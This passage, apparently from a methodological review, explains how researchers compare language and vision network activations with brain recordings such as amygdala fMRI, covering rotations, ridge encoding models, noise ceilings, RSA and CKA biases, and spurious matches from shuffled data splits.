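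Random, unrelated encodings are the worst case, and networks that learn from similar data may arrive at similar encodings. The calculation still shows that superposition can hide a match, so a low score doesn't rule out shared content. Most concerns about claims of brain similarity are about the opposite error, in which a match looks better than it is.

One remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, only a few of which are active at once. When Liu and colleagues trained such networks on simulated data with known concepts, the rewritten activations matched almost perfectly wherever the theory predicted that the concepts were recoverable. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) matches the rewritten activations of a vision model to voxels. This method separates signals that are mixed together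 in the model's activations, but each voxel still combines the activity of many neurons.

### Layers, areas and time

A network's layers can be compared with brain areas, since both process information in stages. This comparison works best for vision. *Convergent transformations of visual representation in brains and models* (2025) uses deep networks and fMRI responses to images to trace how visual information moves through the cortex. One route runs along the side and upper part of the brain and responds selectively to biological and social content.

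The defensive circuit has two-way connections and shortcuts, so its regions don't form a simple sequence of stages. A transformer's layers all have the same basic design, so the wiring of layer 40 gives no reason to compare it with the amygdala rather than the hypothalamus. Researchers can instead look for units by function, using the kind of localizer task that neuroscientists use to find brain areas, but they then need evidence that the units and the area share more than a response to the task. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a review, similarly argues that even a unit that modelled a single neuron perfectly would mean little to someone who didn't know what the network was trained to do and where in the brain the neuron was.

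Time also makes the comparison difficult. A transformer has two sequences, the order of its layers and the order of the words. For each word, activity passes once through the layers, and a mechanism called attention lets a layer use what the network computed for earlier words. The brain keeps no such word-by-word record. To retain earlier information, it has to sustain activity, as in the transition-zone neurons that stayed active for 20 seconds in Mills and colleagues' mice, or change its connections or chemistry.

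The order of the words can correspond to the seconds a person spends reading them, which fMRI can roughly track. The order of the layers might correspond to the stages by which a brain processes a single word, but these take a fraction of a second in total, and fMRI is too slow to separate them. So a good fit between layer 40 and the amygdala doesn't mean that the two become active at the same stage of processing.

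Networks also lack the brain's variety of cells. A unit can raise the activity of some units it connects to and lower that of others, whereas a typical neuron mainly excites or mainly inhibits. Language models have no equivalent of the CRF and SOM cells of the central nucleus, which promote opposite behaviours in mice, or of adrenaline and cortisol. These differences don't affect a claim that a network carries the same information as the circuit, but a claim that its parts work in the same way has to be made at a level of description where cell types and hormones don't matter. It's hard to see what that level would be for a response that consists partly of releasing hormones.

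### How a rotation hides a match

Even if units and neurons were alike in every other way, the same information could be spread across them differently. Suppose a network has two units and a brain area has two neurons. Unit 1 produces 5 for anything dangerous and 0 for anything safe, and unit 2 produces 5 for animals and 0 for objects. The table gives the neurons' firing as a change from the resting rate, so values can be negative.

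| Stimulus | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growling dog | 5 | 5 | −1 | 7 |
| Gun | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Kitten | 0 | 5 | −4 | 3 |
| Teacup | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neurons' numbers are the units' numbers after a rotation of about 53 degrees. Neuron 1 is 0.6 × unit 1 − 0.8 × unit 2, and neuron 2 is 0.8 × unit 1 + 0.6 × unit 2. If we plot each stimulus as a point, the gun and the teacup are 5 apart in the network and √(3² + 4²) = 5 apart in the brain area. The gun and the kitten are about 7.07 apart in both. Each of the six pairs is as far apart in the network as in the brain area, so a method that compares only the arrangement of the stimuli gives a perfect score.

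But single units no longer match single neurons. Neuron 2 comes closest to unit 1, with a correlation of 0.8, but it responds almost as strongly to a kitten as to a gun. The mismatch can be much larger with more neurons. If a rotation spread the danger signal evenly over 100 neurons that varied independently and by equal amounts, the best single neuron would have a correlation of only 0.1 with it. A weighted sum of the neurons still recovers the danger signal. In the two-neuron example, 0.6 × neuron 1 + 0.8 × neuron 2 gives 5 for the dog and the gun and 0 for the kitten and the teacup.

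A linear map allows more than a rotation because it can also stretch and shrink. In another brain area, one neuron might respond to danger and another to animals, but with danger raising the first neuron's firing by only 0.05. A gun and a teacup would then produce almost the same response. A regression on the network's units would still predict both neurons perfectly, by giving unit 1 a weight of 0.01. In real recordings, noise would probably hide such a small signal.

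### Choosing how strict to be

The table lists the mappings in common use, starting with the strictest, which ignores the least. Its last column comes from *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025), which compared 35 vision networks with one another and checked how well each method separated pairs within a design family from pairs across families. A higher d′ ("d-prime") means a cleaner separation.

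| Correspondence | What it ignores | What still has to agree | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit to one neuron or voxel | The order in which units are listed | Each unit's responses | 3.59 |
| Rotation | How the information is divided among units | Distances between stimuli | 3.03 |
| Shared arrangement only (RSA) | The same as a rotation, and overall scale | Relative distances between stimuli | 3.95 |
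| Arbitrary linear map | Also how strongly each property affects the activity | Whether one system's responses can be computed from the other's | 2.02 |

RSA doesn't build a map between two systems, but getting all their distances to agree is harder than achieving a good linear fit. If the distances all agree, the systems can be lined up with just a rotation, perhaps combined with a reflection or a shift. For the one-to-one row, Wu and colleagues used soft matching, a version of one-to-one matching that Khosla and Williams (2023) developed in *Soft Matching Distance* for networks of different sizes.

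A looser map makes a match easier to obtain because the researcher has more freedom to adjust the network's activations. Pairing a voxel with one of 4,000 units involves a single choice, while a linear map from those units to the voxel has 4,000 weights to fit. Testing on new stimuli guards against weights that fit only the original ones, but it doesn't help if many different networks could predict the voxel well. A match is evidence for a particular network only to the extent that other networks would not have produced it.

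In practice, quite different networks often pass a linear regression test. Khosla and Williams compared four image-recognition networks with three streams of the human visual system. Linear regression gave similar results for every combination, even for streams that neuroscientists associate with action and social perception rather than object recognition. Soft matching, by contrast, favoured the object-recognition stream over the others and convolutional networks over transformers. Linear fitting can also make the networks themselves more alike. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) reports that different networks' arrangements of images typically correlated at 0.2 to 0.5. The arrangements became much more similar after the networks were fitted to people's judgements of which of several objects was the odd one out.

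Thobani and colleagues found that the strictest mapping available can be too strict, although these results seem to favour it. People's brains differ, and estimates of the number of neurons in the neocortex vary by up to a factor of two. When the researchers predicted one person's visual responses from another's, soft matching did poorly and linear regression did best. Regression was also better at telling visual areas apart, because it identified the same area in different people more reliably. In simulated networks, a very flexible nonlinear mapping was too loose and blurred the differences between layers.

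Thobani and colleagues therefore recommend using the strictest mapping that still matches two real brains to each other as well as possible, and using it in both directions. When they predicted brain activity from several vision networks, the scores barely differed, but predicting the networks from the brain separated them clearly. For fear, researchers would first need to find out what kind of map predicts one person's amygdala from another's. If a second human amygdala would also fail a test, a model's failure on that test doesn't show that it differs from a human.

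### Single units and the language network

Language models can be used to test directly whether single units are worth comparing with the brain. If the choice of units is arbitrary, rotating the activations should not change how well the best single unit predicts a voxel. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues tested this in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (November 2026), using 12 language models of up to about 3 billion parameters and fMRI data from nine people who had read up to 627 sentences. The voxels came from the language network, a set of frontal and temporal areas that respond to language.

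For each voxel, the researchers used part of the data to find the unit whose activations correlated most strongly with it, positively or negatively. They then measured the correlation on passages they had held back. Next they randomly rotated the model's activations, which left all distances between sentences unchanged, and repeated the search. The average correlation fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. It fell for all 12 models in both.

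Khosla and Williams warn that picking the best single unit favours networks with many units, because there are more to choose from. That can't explain the fall, since a rotation doesn't change the number of units. So the models' original units resemble voxels in some way that randomly mixed units don't. The average correlation between models also fell, from 0.27 to 0.25. In models that the researchers followed through training, the original units' advantage started near zero and grew. Three of the 12 models use the Mamba design, which carries a running state forward instead of using attention, and they showed a similar pattern.

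The effect is very small. A correlation of 0.07 corresponds to about half a percent of the variation in a voxel's responses, and roughly three quarters or more of the correlation remained after the rotation. The effect is small partly because the data are noisy. The same voxel's responses in two sessions had an average correlation of only 0.089 in one experiment and 0.131 in the other. The result also depends somewhat on the method. When de Varda and colleagues counted only positive correlations as matches, the difference in the second experiment became marginal, which they attributed to a quirk of one large GPT-2 model.

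De Varda and colleagues call the units "partially canonical" because the original units did better than random mixtures but worse than the best mixture. Across all voxels in the language network, the original units scored 0.044 and 0.047, and the best mixture (a rotation of the units) scored 0.057 and 0.067. This gap seems to be smaller in vision. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) found that vision and hearing networks share preferred axes with the brain, and de Varda and colleagues note that the original units there come much closer to the best mixture.

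None of this shows that a particular unit corresponds to a particular voxel, let alone a neuron. The study averaged each model's activations over the words of a sentence, so it didn't test timing, and it covered the language network rather than the amygdala. Its closest result to fear concerns people's ratings of the things words refer to, based on how pleasant, arousing and controllable they are. "Panic", for example, scores low on pleasantness and control and high on arousal. In nine of the 12 models, the best single units followed these ratings more closely than the best randomly mixed units did, but a well-chosen rotation did much better than either.

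A researcher who wants to compare a model with the amygdala therefore has more reason to use a direction than a single unit. The researcher can derive an "afraid" direction from written stories alone and fix it before looking at any scans. The direction then gives one number per passage, which the researcher can compare directly with the amygdala's response without fitting any weights to the brain data.

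## Measures of similarity between network activity and brain activity

Most studies compare the brain with all the units in a layer rather than with a single direction, so they must reduce thousands of activations and many voxels to one similarity score. The second premise depends on both a sensible pairing of network and brain and a score that reflects the similarity researchers care about.

### Predicting brain responses from activations

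An encoding model is a regression that predicts brain activity from a network's activations for the same stimuli. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, fitted encoding models to several sets of brain recordings using GPT2-XL, an older language model with 48 layers. In one set, five people had listened to eight stories in a scanner. The procedure had five steps:

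1. The network processed the text of the stories that the people had heard.
2. The researchers recorded one layer's activations for each word. In GPT2-XL, this gives 1,600 numbers per word.
3. The scanner took an image every 2 seconds. To allow for the slow blood response, the researchers paired each image with the word closest to 4 seconds earlier.
4. For each brain region, they fitted a regression on some of the stories. It gave each unit a weight, so that the weighted sum of the activations came close to the region's response.
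5. They used these weights to predict the responses to stories they had held back, and compared the predictions with the recordings.

They repeated this for every layer and kept the best one. The fixed delay in step 3 is a simplification because the slow responses to neighbouring words overlap.

Ordinary regression would work badly in step 4. In another of the datasets, people read only 384 sentences in one experiment and 243 in the other. With 1,600 weights to adjust, a regression could reproduce all of these responses perfectly, noise included, and then fail on new sentences. Researchers therefore use ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

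squared error + λ × (sum of the squared weights).

The second term penalises large weights. The researchers try several values of λ and keep the one that works best on data set aside for this. The final test must use data that played no part in fitting the weights or choosing λ. Mistakes in dividing the data can greatly inflate the score.

Feghhi and colleagues measure success with the out-of-sample R²:

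R² = 1 − (model's mean squared error ÷ mean squared error of always guessing the training average).

Suppose a voxel's average response in the training data was 0, and its responses to four new passages were 2, −1, 1 and −2. Guessing 0 each time gives squared errors of 4, 1, 1 and 4, for a total of 10. If the model predicts 1, 0, 1 and −1, its squared errors total 3, and R² is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. A model that does worse than the training average gets a negative R². Feghhi and colleagues set negative values to zero before averaging over voxels, so that a few very noisy voxels don't dominate the result. As a side effect, the average over many voxels of pure noise would be slightly above zero.

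Some studies report R², and others report the correlation between predicted and recorded responses. Both are called a "brain score", although a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.09.

### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model of the amygdala would not predict its recorded activity perfectly, because the same passage produces a somewhat different recording each time. The noise ceiling is the best score that any model could reach, given this noise. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, define it as the correlation between the recorded response and the response without noise. If researchers average over n presentations of each stimulus, and the stimuli affect the brain in the same way every time, then

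ceiling = √(S ÷ (S + N/n)),

where S is the variance that the stimuli cause and N is the variance of the noise. If the noise has nine times the variance of the signal, the ceiling is √(1/10) = 0.32 for a single presentation and √(1/2) = 0.71 for an average of nine.

Researchers usually divide a model's correlation by the ceiling. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) uses an estimated ceiling of 0.32, so a correlation of 0.16 becomes a brain score of 0.5. A reader who sees only the brain score might not realise how little of the recorded activity the model predicts.

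Nobody can record the response without noise, so the ceiling has to be estimated. One common method splits the repetitions into two halves, averages each half and correlates the two averages. If that correlation is r, the estimated ceiling is √(2r/(1 + r)). Maier and colleagues point to earlier work showing that people often mistake r itself for the highest correlation a model could reach. The mistake matters most when the data are noisy. For example, if a voxel's two recordings correlate at 0.09, about the average in one of the experiments that de Varda and colleagues used, the ceiling for the averaged recordings is about 0.41. A model with a correlation of 0.06 reaches 15% of that ceiling, but anyone who used 0.09 as the ceiling would report 67%.

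*TRIBE* (2025), which describes a model that predicts fMRI responses to films across the whole brain, makes a similar error. The model's correlation averaged 0.54 of the ceiling, and the paper equates this with 54% of the explainable variance. Explained variance is proportional to the square of the correlation, so the figure should be about 29%.

Maier and colleagues derived formulas for four common estimators, checked them against simulations and real recordings, and found that existing methods underestimate the ceiling in various settings. One cause is that the brain's response to a stimulus changes between presentations. These methods treat the change as noise, which lowers the estimated ceiling and raises a model's score relative to it. The problem is especially bad for the amygdala, because its response fades quickly with repetition. However, Maier and colleagues also show that one estimator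 tends to overestimate the ceiling when the signal is weak and the recording is short, which is also likely for the amygdala. A fear study should therefore report the raw scores and the ceiling separately.

### Comparing arrangements

Regression needs many stimuli, and experiments on emotion or other complex mental states often have few. In *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues (2026) had scans of 170 people thinking of unusual uses for objects, but each person had seen only about 23 objects per task. They judged this too few to train a useful regression, so they used RSA, which has no weights to fit.

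Representational similarity analysis (RSA) starts by measuring how differently a system responds to the two stimuli in each possible pair. The usual measure of dissimilarity is 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns of activity, so identical patterns get 0. The researcher makes one list of dissimilarities for the network and another for the brain area. With n stimuli, each list has n(n − 1)/2 entries. The RSA score is the correlation between the two lists.

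This version of RSA doesn't capture how information is divided among units, and it also misses overall rises in activity, because a correlation doesn't change if every number in one of the patterns goes up by the same amount. If a snake raised the activity of all the amygdala's voxels equally, compared with a teacup, the dissimilarity between snake and teacup would be zero. This matters a great deal for fear, because researchers look for an overall rise in the standard fear experiments. To detect one, they can use the ordinary distance between the patterns instead.

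Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a related measure that is popular in machine learning. Let X be a table of the network's activations with one row per stimulus and one column per unit, and let Y be the same for the brain with one column per voxel. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The top of the fraction measures how strongly each unit varies together with each voxel, and adds up the squares. The bottom rescales the result so that it lies between 0 and 1. Like RSA, CKA ignores rotations and overall scale. Alex Williams notes in The Transmitter that the two are formally equivalent if RSA includes a step that centres the data, although researchers routinely treat them as separate tools.

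### Four stimuli, two verdicts

An RSA score depends heavily on which stimuli the researcher picks. Suppose a network has a single unit that produces 1 for animals and 0 for objects, and has no information about danger. Suppose also that a brain area produces 1 for anything threatening and 0 for anything safe. Because each stimulus produces one number in each system, the dissimilarity of a pair of stimuli is the difference between their two numbers.

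Set A consists of an attacking dog, a snake, a hairdryer and a chair. Set B consists of an attacking dog, a sleeping dog, an aimed gun and a hairdryer.

| Pair in set A | Network | Threat detector | Pair in set B | Network | Threat detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking dog, snake | 0 | 0 | Attacking dog, sleeping dog | 0 | 1 |
| Attacking dog, hairdryer | 1 | 1 | Attacking dog, gun | 1 | 0 |
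| Attacking dog, chair | 1 | 1 | Attacking dog, hairdryer | 1 | 1 |
| Snake, hairdryer | 1 | 1 | Sleeping dog, gun | 1 | 1 |
| Snake, chair | 1 | 1 | Sleeping dog, hairdryer | 1 | 0 |
| Hairdryer, chair | 0 | 0 | Gun, hairdryer | 0 | 1 |

In set A both animals are dangerous and both objects are safe, so the two lists are identical and the RSA score is 1. In set B the lists agree on only two pairs. Each list averages 2/3, so a 1 is 1/3 above the average and a 0 is 2/3 below it. Multiplying the deviations pair by pair gives 1/9 for each of the two pairs that agree and −2/9 for each of the other four, for a total of −2/3. The squared deviations in each list add up to 4/3, so the correlation is −2/3 ÷ 4/3 = −0.5.

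The network and the brain area are the same in both sets. Only set B can distinguish a threat detector from an animal detector, because it includes a harmless animal and a dangerous object. No score on set A could be evidence for one over the other.

Real stimuli cause the same problem less obviously. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, looked at recordings from an object-recognition area in monkeys that had seen pictures of objects on random backgrounds. They gave vision networks either the same pictures or the same objects on other backgrounds, and used the networks' activations to predict the monkeys' recordings. The networks explained less than half as much of the variance when the backgrounds were different. Much of the original score, which researchers had taken as a measure of object recognition, came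 from the backgrounds.

Like RSA, CKA gives a score of 1 for set A, but it gives exactly 0 for set B, because whether something in that set is an animal is unrelated to whether it is dangerous. So the −0.5 from RSA comes from computing a correlation over six pairs made from only four stimuli, and doesn't show that the network is the opposite of a threat detector.

### Scores that arise by chance

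Even the perfect score in set A is weak evidence that the two systems share anything. There are 24 ways to shuffle the four stimuli in the brain's data while leaving the network's data alone. Eight of them give an RSA score of 1, and the other 16 give −0.5. So two unrelated systems that each split the stimuli into two pairs would match perfectly one time in three.

The problem is worse with CKA, because its average score for unrelated data is above zero. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that this chance level rises with the number of units relative to the number of stimuli. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out that comparisons with brains are especially prone to this bias, since they usually have far more units and voxels than stimuli. In a fear study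 with 60 passages, 4,000 units and the roughly 120 voxels of the amygdala, the expected CKA score would be about 0.81 even if the units and voxels were independent noise with equal variance. Real units and voxels vary together, which lowers the figure, but a score of 0.8 is still uninformative unless the chance level is known.

Searching for the best layer adds a second bias. The best of 96 chance scores is higher than a typical one, so deeper networks look more similar to whatever they are compared with. Gröger and colleagues confirmed this by comparing layers of random numbers. The highest CKA score was larger for 128 layers than for two. Taking the best layer is standard practice. Feghhi and colleagues did so, as did Ismayilzada and colleagues.

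Gröger and colleagues correct both biases by shuffling. They break the link between the two systems by randomly reordering one system's stimuli, compute the score again, and repeat this some 200 times. If the analysis picks the best layer, they also pick the best layer in every shuffle. The threshold τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed, and the calibrated score is

(observed score − τ) ÷ (1 − τ),

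or zero if the observed score is below τ. With a threshold of 0.82, an observed score of 0.85 shrinks to 0.17.

The correction overturned part of a well-known result. Earlier researchers had reported that vision and language models become more alike as they become more capable, which they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis on 204 pairs of models and 1,024 captioned images. After calibration, the correlation between CKA scores and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a measure based only on whether each item has the same ten nearest neighbours in both models. This suggests that more capable models are more similar in which items they place close together, but there is little evidence that they converge on the same overall layout. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation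 Hypothesis?* (2026) has since adopted the same calibration, including the step for choosing layers.

Shuffling has two limits in a fear study. First, it is valid only if the stimuli are interchangeable. Successive passages of one story are not, so researchers would have to keep related passages together when they shuffle. Second, it rules out only matches that arise by chance. If set A grew to 20 dangerous animals and 20 harmless objects, the animal detector would still score 1, and shuffling would almost never produce that score. The calibrated result would be a perfect and highly significant match between a threat detector and a network that detects animals but not threats.

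### Measures that disagree

Different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same models. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared small networks with recordings from two areas of the monkey brain. The choice of measure changed which networks scored as most similar to the brain, and even whether most of the networks scored better than simple baselines.

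One reason is that measures give different weight to large and small patterns in the data. Cloos and colleagues calculated how CKA changes when noise replaces one component of the brain's activity (a pattern across neurons that accounts for some share of the variance). The loss in CKA depends on the square of that share, so small components hardly affect the score. Suppose 90% of the variance in the amygdala's activity follows how much is happening in a story, and 10% follows threat. By their formula, a network that matched the first component perfectly but had only noise for the second would get a CKA score of 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. The same network would get 0.71 on the angular Procrustes score, which is computed after rotating one system's activity to fit the other's as closely as possible. A researcher couldn't tell from either score that threat was the missing component.

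Another approach compares only the information relevant to a task. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, took pairs of categories, such as cars and animals, and found the direction in each system's activity that best separates them. They then measured the correlation between two systems' positions for the same images along these directions, within each category. It is high if the cars positioned closest to the animals in one system are also closest in the other. Two monkeys had a correlation of 0.57 with each other, and 43 vision networks had an average of 0.29 with the monkeys. Networks that were better at recognising images tended to be less similar to the monkeys (the correlation between performance and similarity was −0.70), whereas earlier work using a standard brain score had found that better networks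 were more brain-like.

This measure could suit a fear study well. It would test whether the snake pictures closest to "dangerous" for the network are also the closest for the amygdala, and would leave out everything else the two systems represent. But the amygdala data would have to be good enough to rank individual pictures, and Qian and colleagues used recordings from electrodes inside the brain, averaged over 50 presentations.

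High predictive scores can also be too easy to reach. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with fMRI data from ten people who had watched more than 1,000 short videos. The reference level was how well one person's brain matched another's. With regression, the best models reached or exceeded this level in almost every visual area, but with RSA they didn't. Several models with very different designs and training were also nearly tied for first place, which led the researchers to look at how each area relates to the others. An older study, *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues), similarly found that nine network designs all matched a human object-recognition area well after being trained and fitted to the brain data.

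Two networks can predict a brain area's activity equally well even when one captures fewer of the area's reliable patterns. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) used scans of eight people who had seen the same 515 photographs several times. It identified the patterns of activity in each visual area that reliably returned when a person saw the photographs again, then checked which of these patterns a network's predictions contained. In 29 cases, a trained network and an untrained one of the same design predicted an area almost equally well. In 21 of these, the trained network recovered more of the reliable patterns, by a margin larger than 90% of the differences between human brains with equal predictive accuracy.

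Some findings hold under several measures. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* reports that the features many vision networks share are also the ones most similar to human brain activity. The result held with ridge regression, unpenalised regression and one-to-one matching of units. Williams recommends reporting several measures because no single one can capture everything that matters.

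### Tests on systems with a known structure

A direct way to check a measure is to use it where the right answer is known. Cloos and colleagues began with random numbers and adjusted them step by step to raise their similarity to recordings of monkey brain activity. In one dataset, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. The adjusted numbers reached CKA scores near 1 but still contained less information than the recordings about which one the monkey was attending to. Unpenalised regression without held-out data had the same problem, as did some versions of ridge regression even with held-out data.

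Cloos and colleagues also found that no single score counts as good across measures and datasets. They looked for the similarity score at which the artificial data contained about 90% of the task information in the recordings. Within a single dataset, this score ranged from below 0.5 on one measure to almost 1 on another. For angular Procrustes, it was about 0.5 in one dataset and 0.8 in another. A claim that a network is "0.8 similar" to the amygdala can't be interpreted without knowing the measure, the data and some reference score.

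Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, replaced the brain with an artificial network of known design and tested whether the usual methods would identify it. The candidates included another copy of the same design, trained from a different random start. The recordings had no noise and covered 3,000 units per layer, far better conditions than in any brain study. With regression, the best match usually had the right design, but for several layers it had a wrong one. For some layers of ResNet18, which has no feedback connections, the best match was a network that has them. A neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain area would have concluded that the area uses feedback.

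CKA scored the right design highest for every network tested, though sometimes by a small margin. When the researchers removed the exact design from the candidates, both methods often failed to distinguish its general type from the others. The designs were also easier to identify with natural photographs than with images of texture and noise. Surprisingly, AlexNet, an early vision network, predicted recordings from monkey brains about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet. Taken at face value, this would mean that a monkey's visual cortex is as similar to AlexNet as another AlexNet is.

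Adding realistic noise makes identification harder. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* tested this with people's odd-one-out judgements instead of brain recordings. The researchers fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million judgements and used each one to generate artificial answers about as inconsistent as real people's. They then fitted all 20 models to the artificial answers and checked whether the model that had produced them fit best. Even with millions of answers, it did so less than 80% of the time, though guessing would have been right only 5% of the time. The errors consistently favoured certain models, so collecting more data would not average them out.

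*Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* describes a case in which the models that best predicted recordings from a real brain circuit did not match key properties of that circuit. For the amygdala, habituation would be one property to check.

Network activity and brain recordings can therefore be mapped to each other, as the second premise requires, but many different networks can pass the common tests. Researchers could check how serious this problem is for the amygdala without scanning anyone. They would simulate one set of amygdala responses that encodes threat and another that encodes how exciting or surprising each passage is, add as much noise as real scans contain, and apply the planned measure to both sets, using the planned stimuli. If the network's "afraid" direction scored about as well on the second set as on the first, the real experiment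 could not show that the network matches the amygdala's response to threat.

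## How spurious matches arise and which controls remove them

The third premise is that nothing except the claimed shared property produces the match. The best evidence on how this premise can fail comes from language research. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. They reported that GPT2-XL explained all the explainable variance in one set, that models better at predicting the next word also predicted the recordings better, and that even untrained networks did surprisingly well. They concluded that prediction shapes how the brain understands language, and that the transformer design may be somewhat brain-like. Several later studies built on these results, but much of the evidence for those results turned out to have simpler explanations.

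### Test sentences next to training sentences

In one of the three datasets, people in a scanner read passages of three or four sentences, one sentence every 8 seconds. Brain activity at one moment resembles activity a few seconds earlier, partly because the blood response is slow and partly because attention and head position drift. Schrimpf and colleagues assigned sentences to the training and test data at random (a shuffled split). For most test sentences, the training data therefore included responses to neighbouring sentences, and the regression could score well by predicting a similar response.

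To measure the effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a model that contains no information about language. It gives each sentence a list of numbers, with one entry for every sentence in the experiment. The sentence's own entry is the largest, its neighbours in the same passage get smaller values, and all other entries are zero. For example, the second sentence of a four-sentence passage might get 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 for that passage, and zeros for the hundreds of sentences in other passages. These numbers depend only on the sentence's position, so they would be the same whatever the passage was about.

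With shuffled splits, this model predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did in both reading experiments. It accounted for 81.5% of the variance GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other. In another dataset, where people listened to stories, its R² was about 100 times as large as GPT2-XL's.

Percentages like these come from comparing three regressions. Suppose a network alone explains 4% of the variance in a voxel, a simple model alone explains 3%, and the two together explain 4.5%. The network then adds 1.5 percentage points to the simple model, so the simple model accounts for 1 − 1.5/4 = 62.5% of what the network explains.

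A contiguous split fixes this by holding out whole passages or stories for the test. The language-free model then scores exactly zero, because its numbers for a new passage are unrelated to those it was fitted on. GPT2-XL's scores also fell, and on the stories it did no better than chance.

The change also reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers. The early and late layers predicted the reading data best with shuffled splits, but the middle layers did best with contiguous splits. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.929 in one experiment and −0.764 in the other. A researcher who used shuffled splits to find the layer most like the amygdala could easily pick one that ranks near the bottom with contiguous splits.

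Some of what the language-free model predicted probably reflected the sentences' meaning, because sentences in one passage share a topic as well as a moment in time. The shuffled split can't separate the effect of meaning from that of timing. A frightening story would pose the same problem, because a reader who is tense during one sentence is likely to be tense during the next. A fear study should therefore hold out whole stories.

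### What an untrained network can predict

An untrained network has random weights, so a match with the brain can't come from anything it has learned. Feghhi and colleagues traced the untrained GPT2-XL's success on the reading data to the length of the sentences and their position in the passage.

An untrained network represents sentence length and position by accident. A nonlinearity in its first layer turns inputs that average zero into outputs that average slightly more than zero. When researchers add up the activations over all the words of a sentence, longer sentences therefore get larger totals. The network also adds a fixed list of numbers to each token depending on its position in the text. These numbers are random before training, but they are the same for every passage, so the activations for all third sentences are somewhat similar.

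Sentence length and position accounted for 98.4% of what the untrained network explained in one experiment and all of it in the other. The network's random connections added nothing detectable. These data therefore provide no evidence that the transformer design is brain-like before training.

It's less clear why the brain's responses follow position. In some recordings, activity rises over the course of a sentence as the reader puts its meaning together, so a position signal can reflect real language processing. Threat can also follow position, because tension in a thriller usually builds towards the end. If the two were correlated at 0.9 across the passages, removing position statistically would also remove 81% of the variance in threat. It would be better to write stories in which the danger comes early, late or not at all.

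### Properties that occur together

Stimuli have many properties that vary together, and a spurious match can arise when a network represents one while the brain area responds to another. For example, Toneva's text-only models represented the letters in words while the auditory cortex responded to the sounds, and words with more letters tend to have more sounds when spoken.

Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023), in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, tested this with scans of six people who had both read and listened to the same stories. The researchers took three text models and two speech models, and removed simple properties from their activations one at a time:

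1. They fitted a regression that predicted each unit's activation from the property, such as the number of letters heard or read during each 2-second scan.
2. They subtracted the prediction, which left the part of the activation that the property could not explain.
3. They fitted a new encoding model to what was left and compared its brain score with the original.

For the text models, simple textual properties such as the number of letters fully explained the match with the auditory cortex. Removing these properties hardly changed the match with language areas further along in processing, so the removal had not simply damaged the activations, which would have lowered the scores everywhere. After the removal, the speech models still predicted the early auditory cortex but could no longer predict the later language areas.

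The subtraction removes only linear relationships, so a unit that responds only to five-letter words would keep most of its information about word length. This matters less because the encoding model is also linear.

A harder problem is that researchers must think of a property before they can remove it. Toneva says her group noticed the word-length problem only because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. It was obviously suspicious that a text model predicted activity there. If the same model predicted amygdala activity from frightening passages, many people would find the result plausible and might not look for another cause. Other possible causes include the number of characters in a scene, how much dialogue it contains, how surprising the words are and how vividly the author describes faces.

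### The enlarged study and the replies

The UCLA group later repeated its analysis on a larger scale. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Nature Communications, 2026), Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues tested 45 models on the same three datasets. Two are the fMRI recordings of people reading passages and listening to stories. The third comes from electrodes on the brain's surface, which recorded five people as they read 52 sentences.

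With shuffled splits, the language-free model accounted for more than 80% of what GPT2-XL explained in the reading data, more than 50% in the electrode data and nearly all of it in the story data. With contiguous splits, two of the main claims from 2021 no longer held. Models that read only from left to right did not consistently predict brain activity better than other language models. Among models that use context, those better at predicting the next word were not reliably better at predicting brain activity.

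Even with correct splits, Hadidi and colleagues found that simple features accounted for most of what GPT2-XL explained. Their baseline used position and word count, and for the reading data they added a fixed list of numbers representing each word's meaning regardless of context. This baseline accounted for more than 85% of what the trained GPT2-XL explained in the reading data, more than 80% in the electrode data and nearly all of it in the stories. Adding GPT2-XL to the baseline significantly improved the prediction in only about 3.4% of voxels and 4.7% of electrodes. Position and word count accounted for more than 98% of what the untrained GPT2-XL explained in all three datasets.

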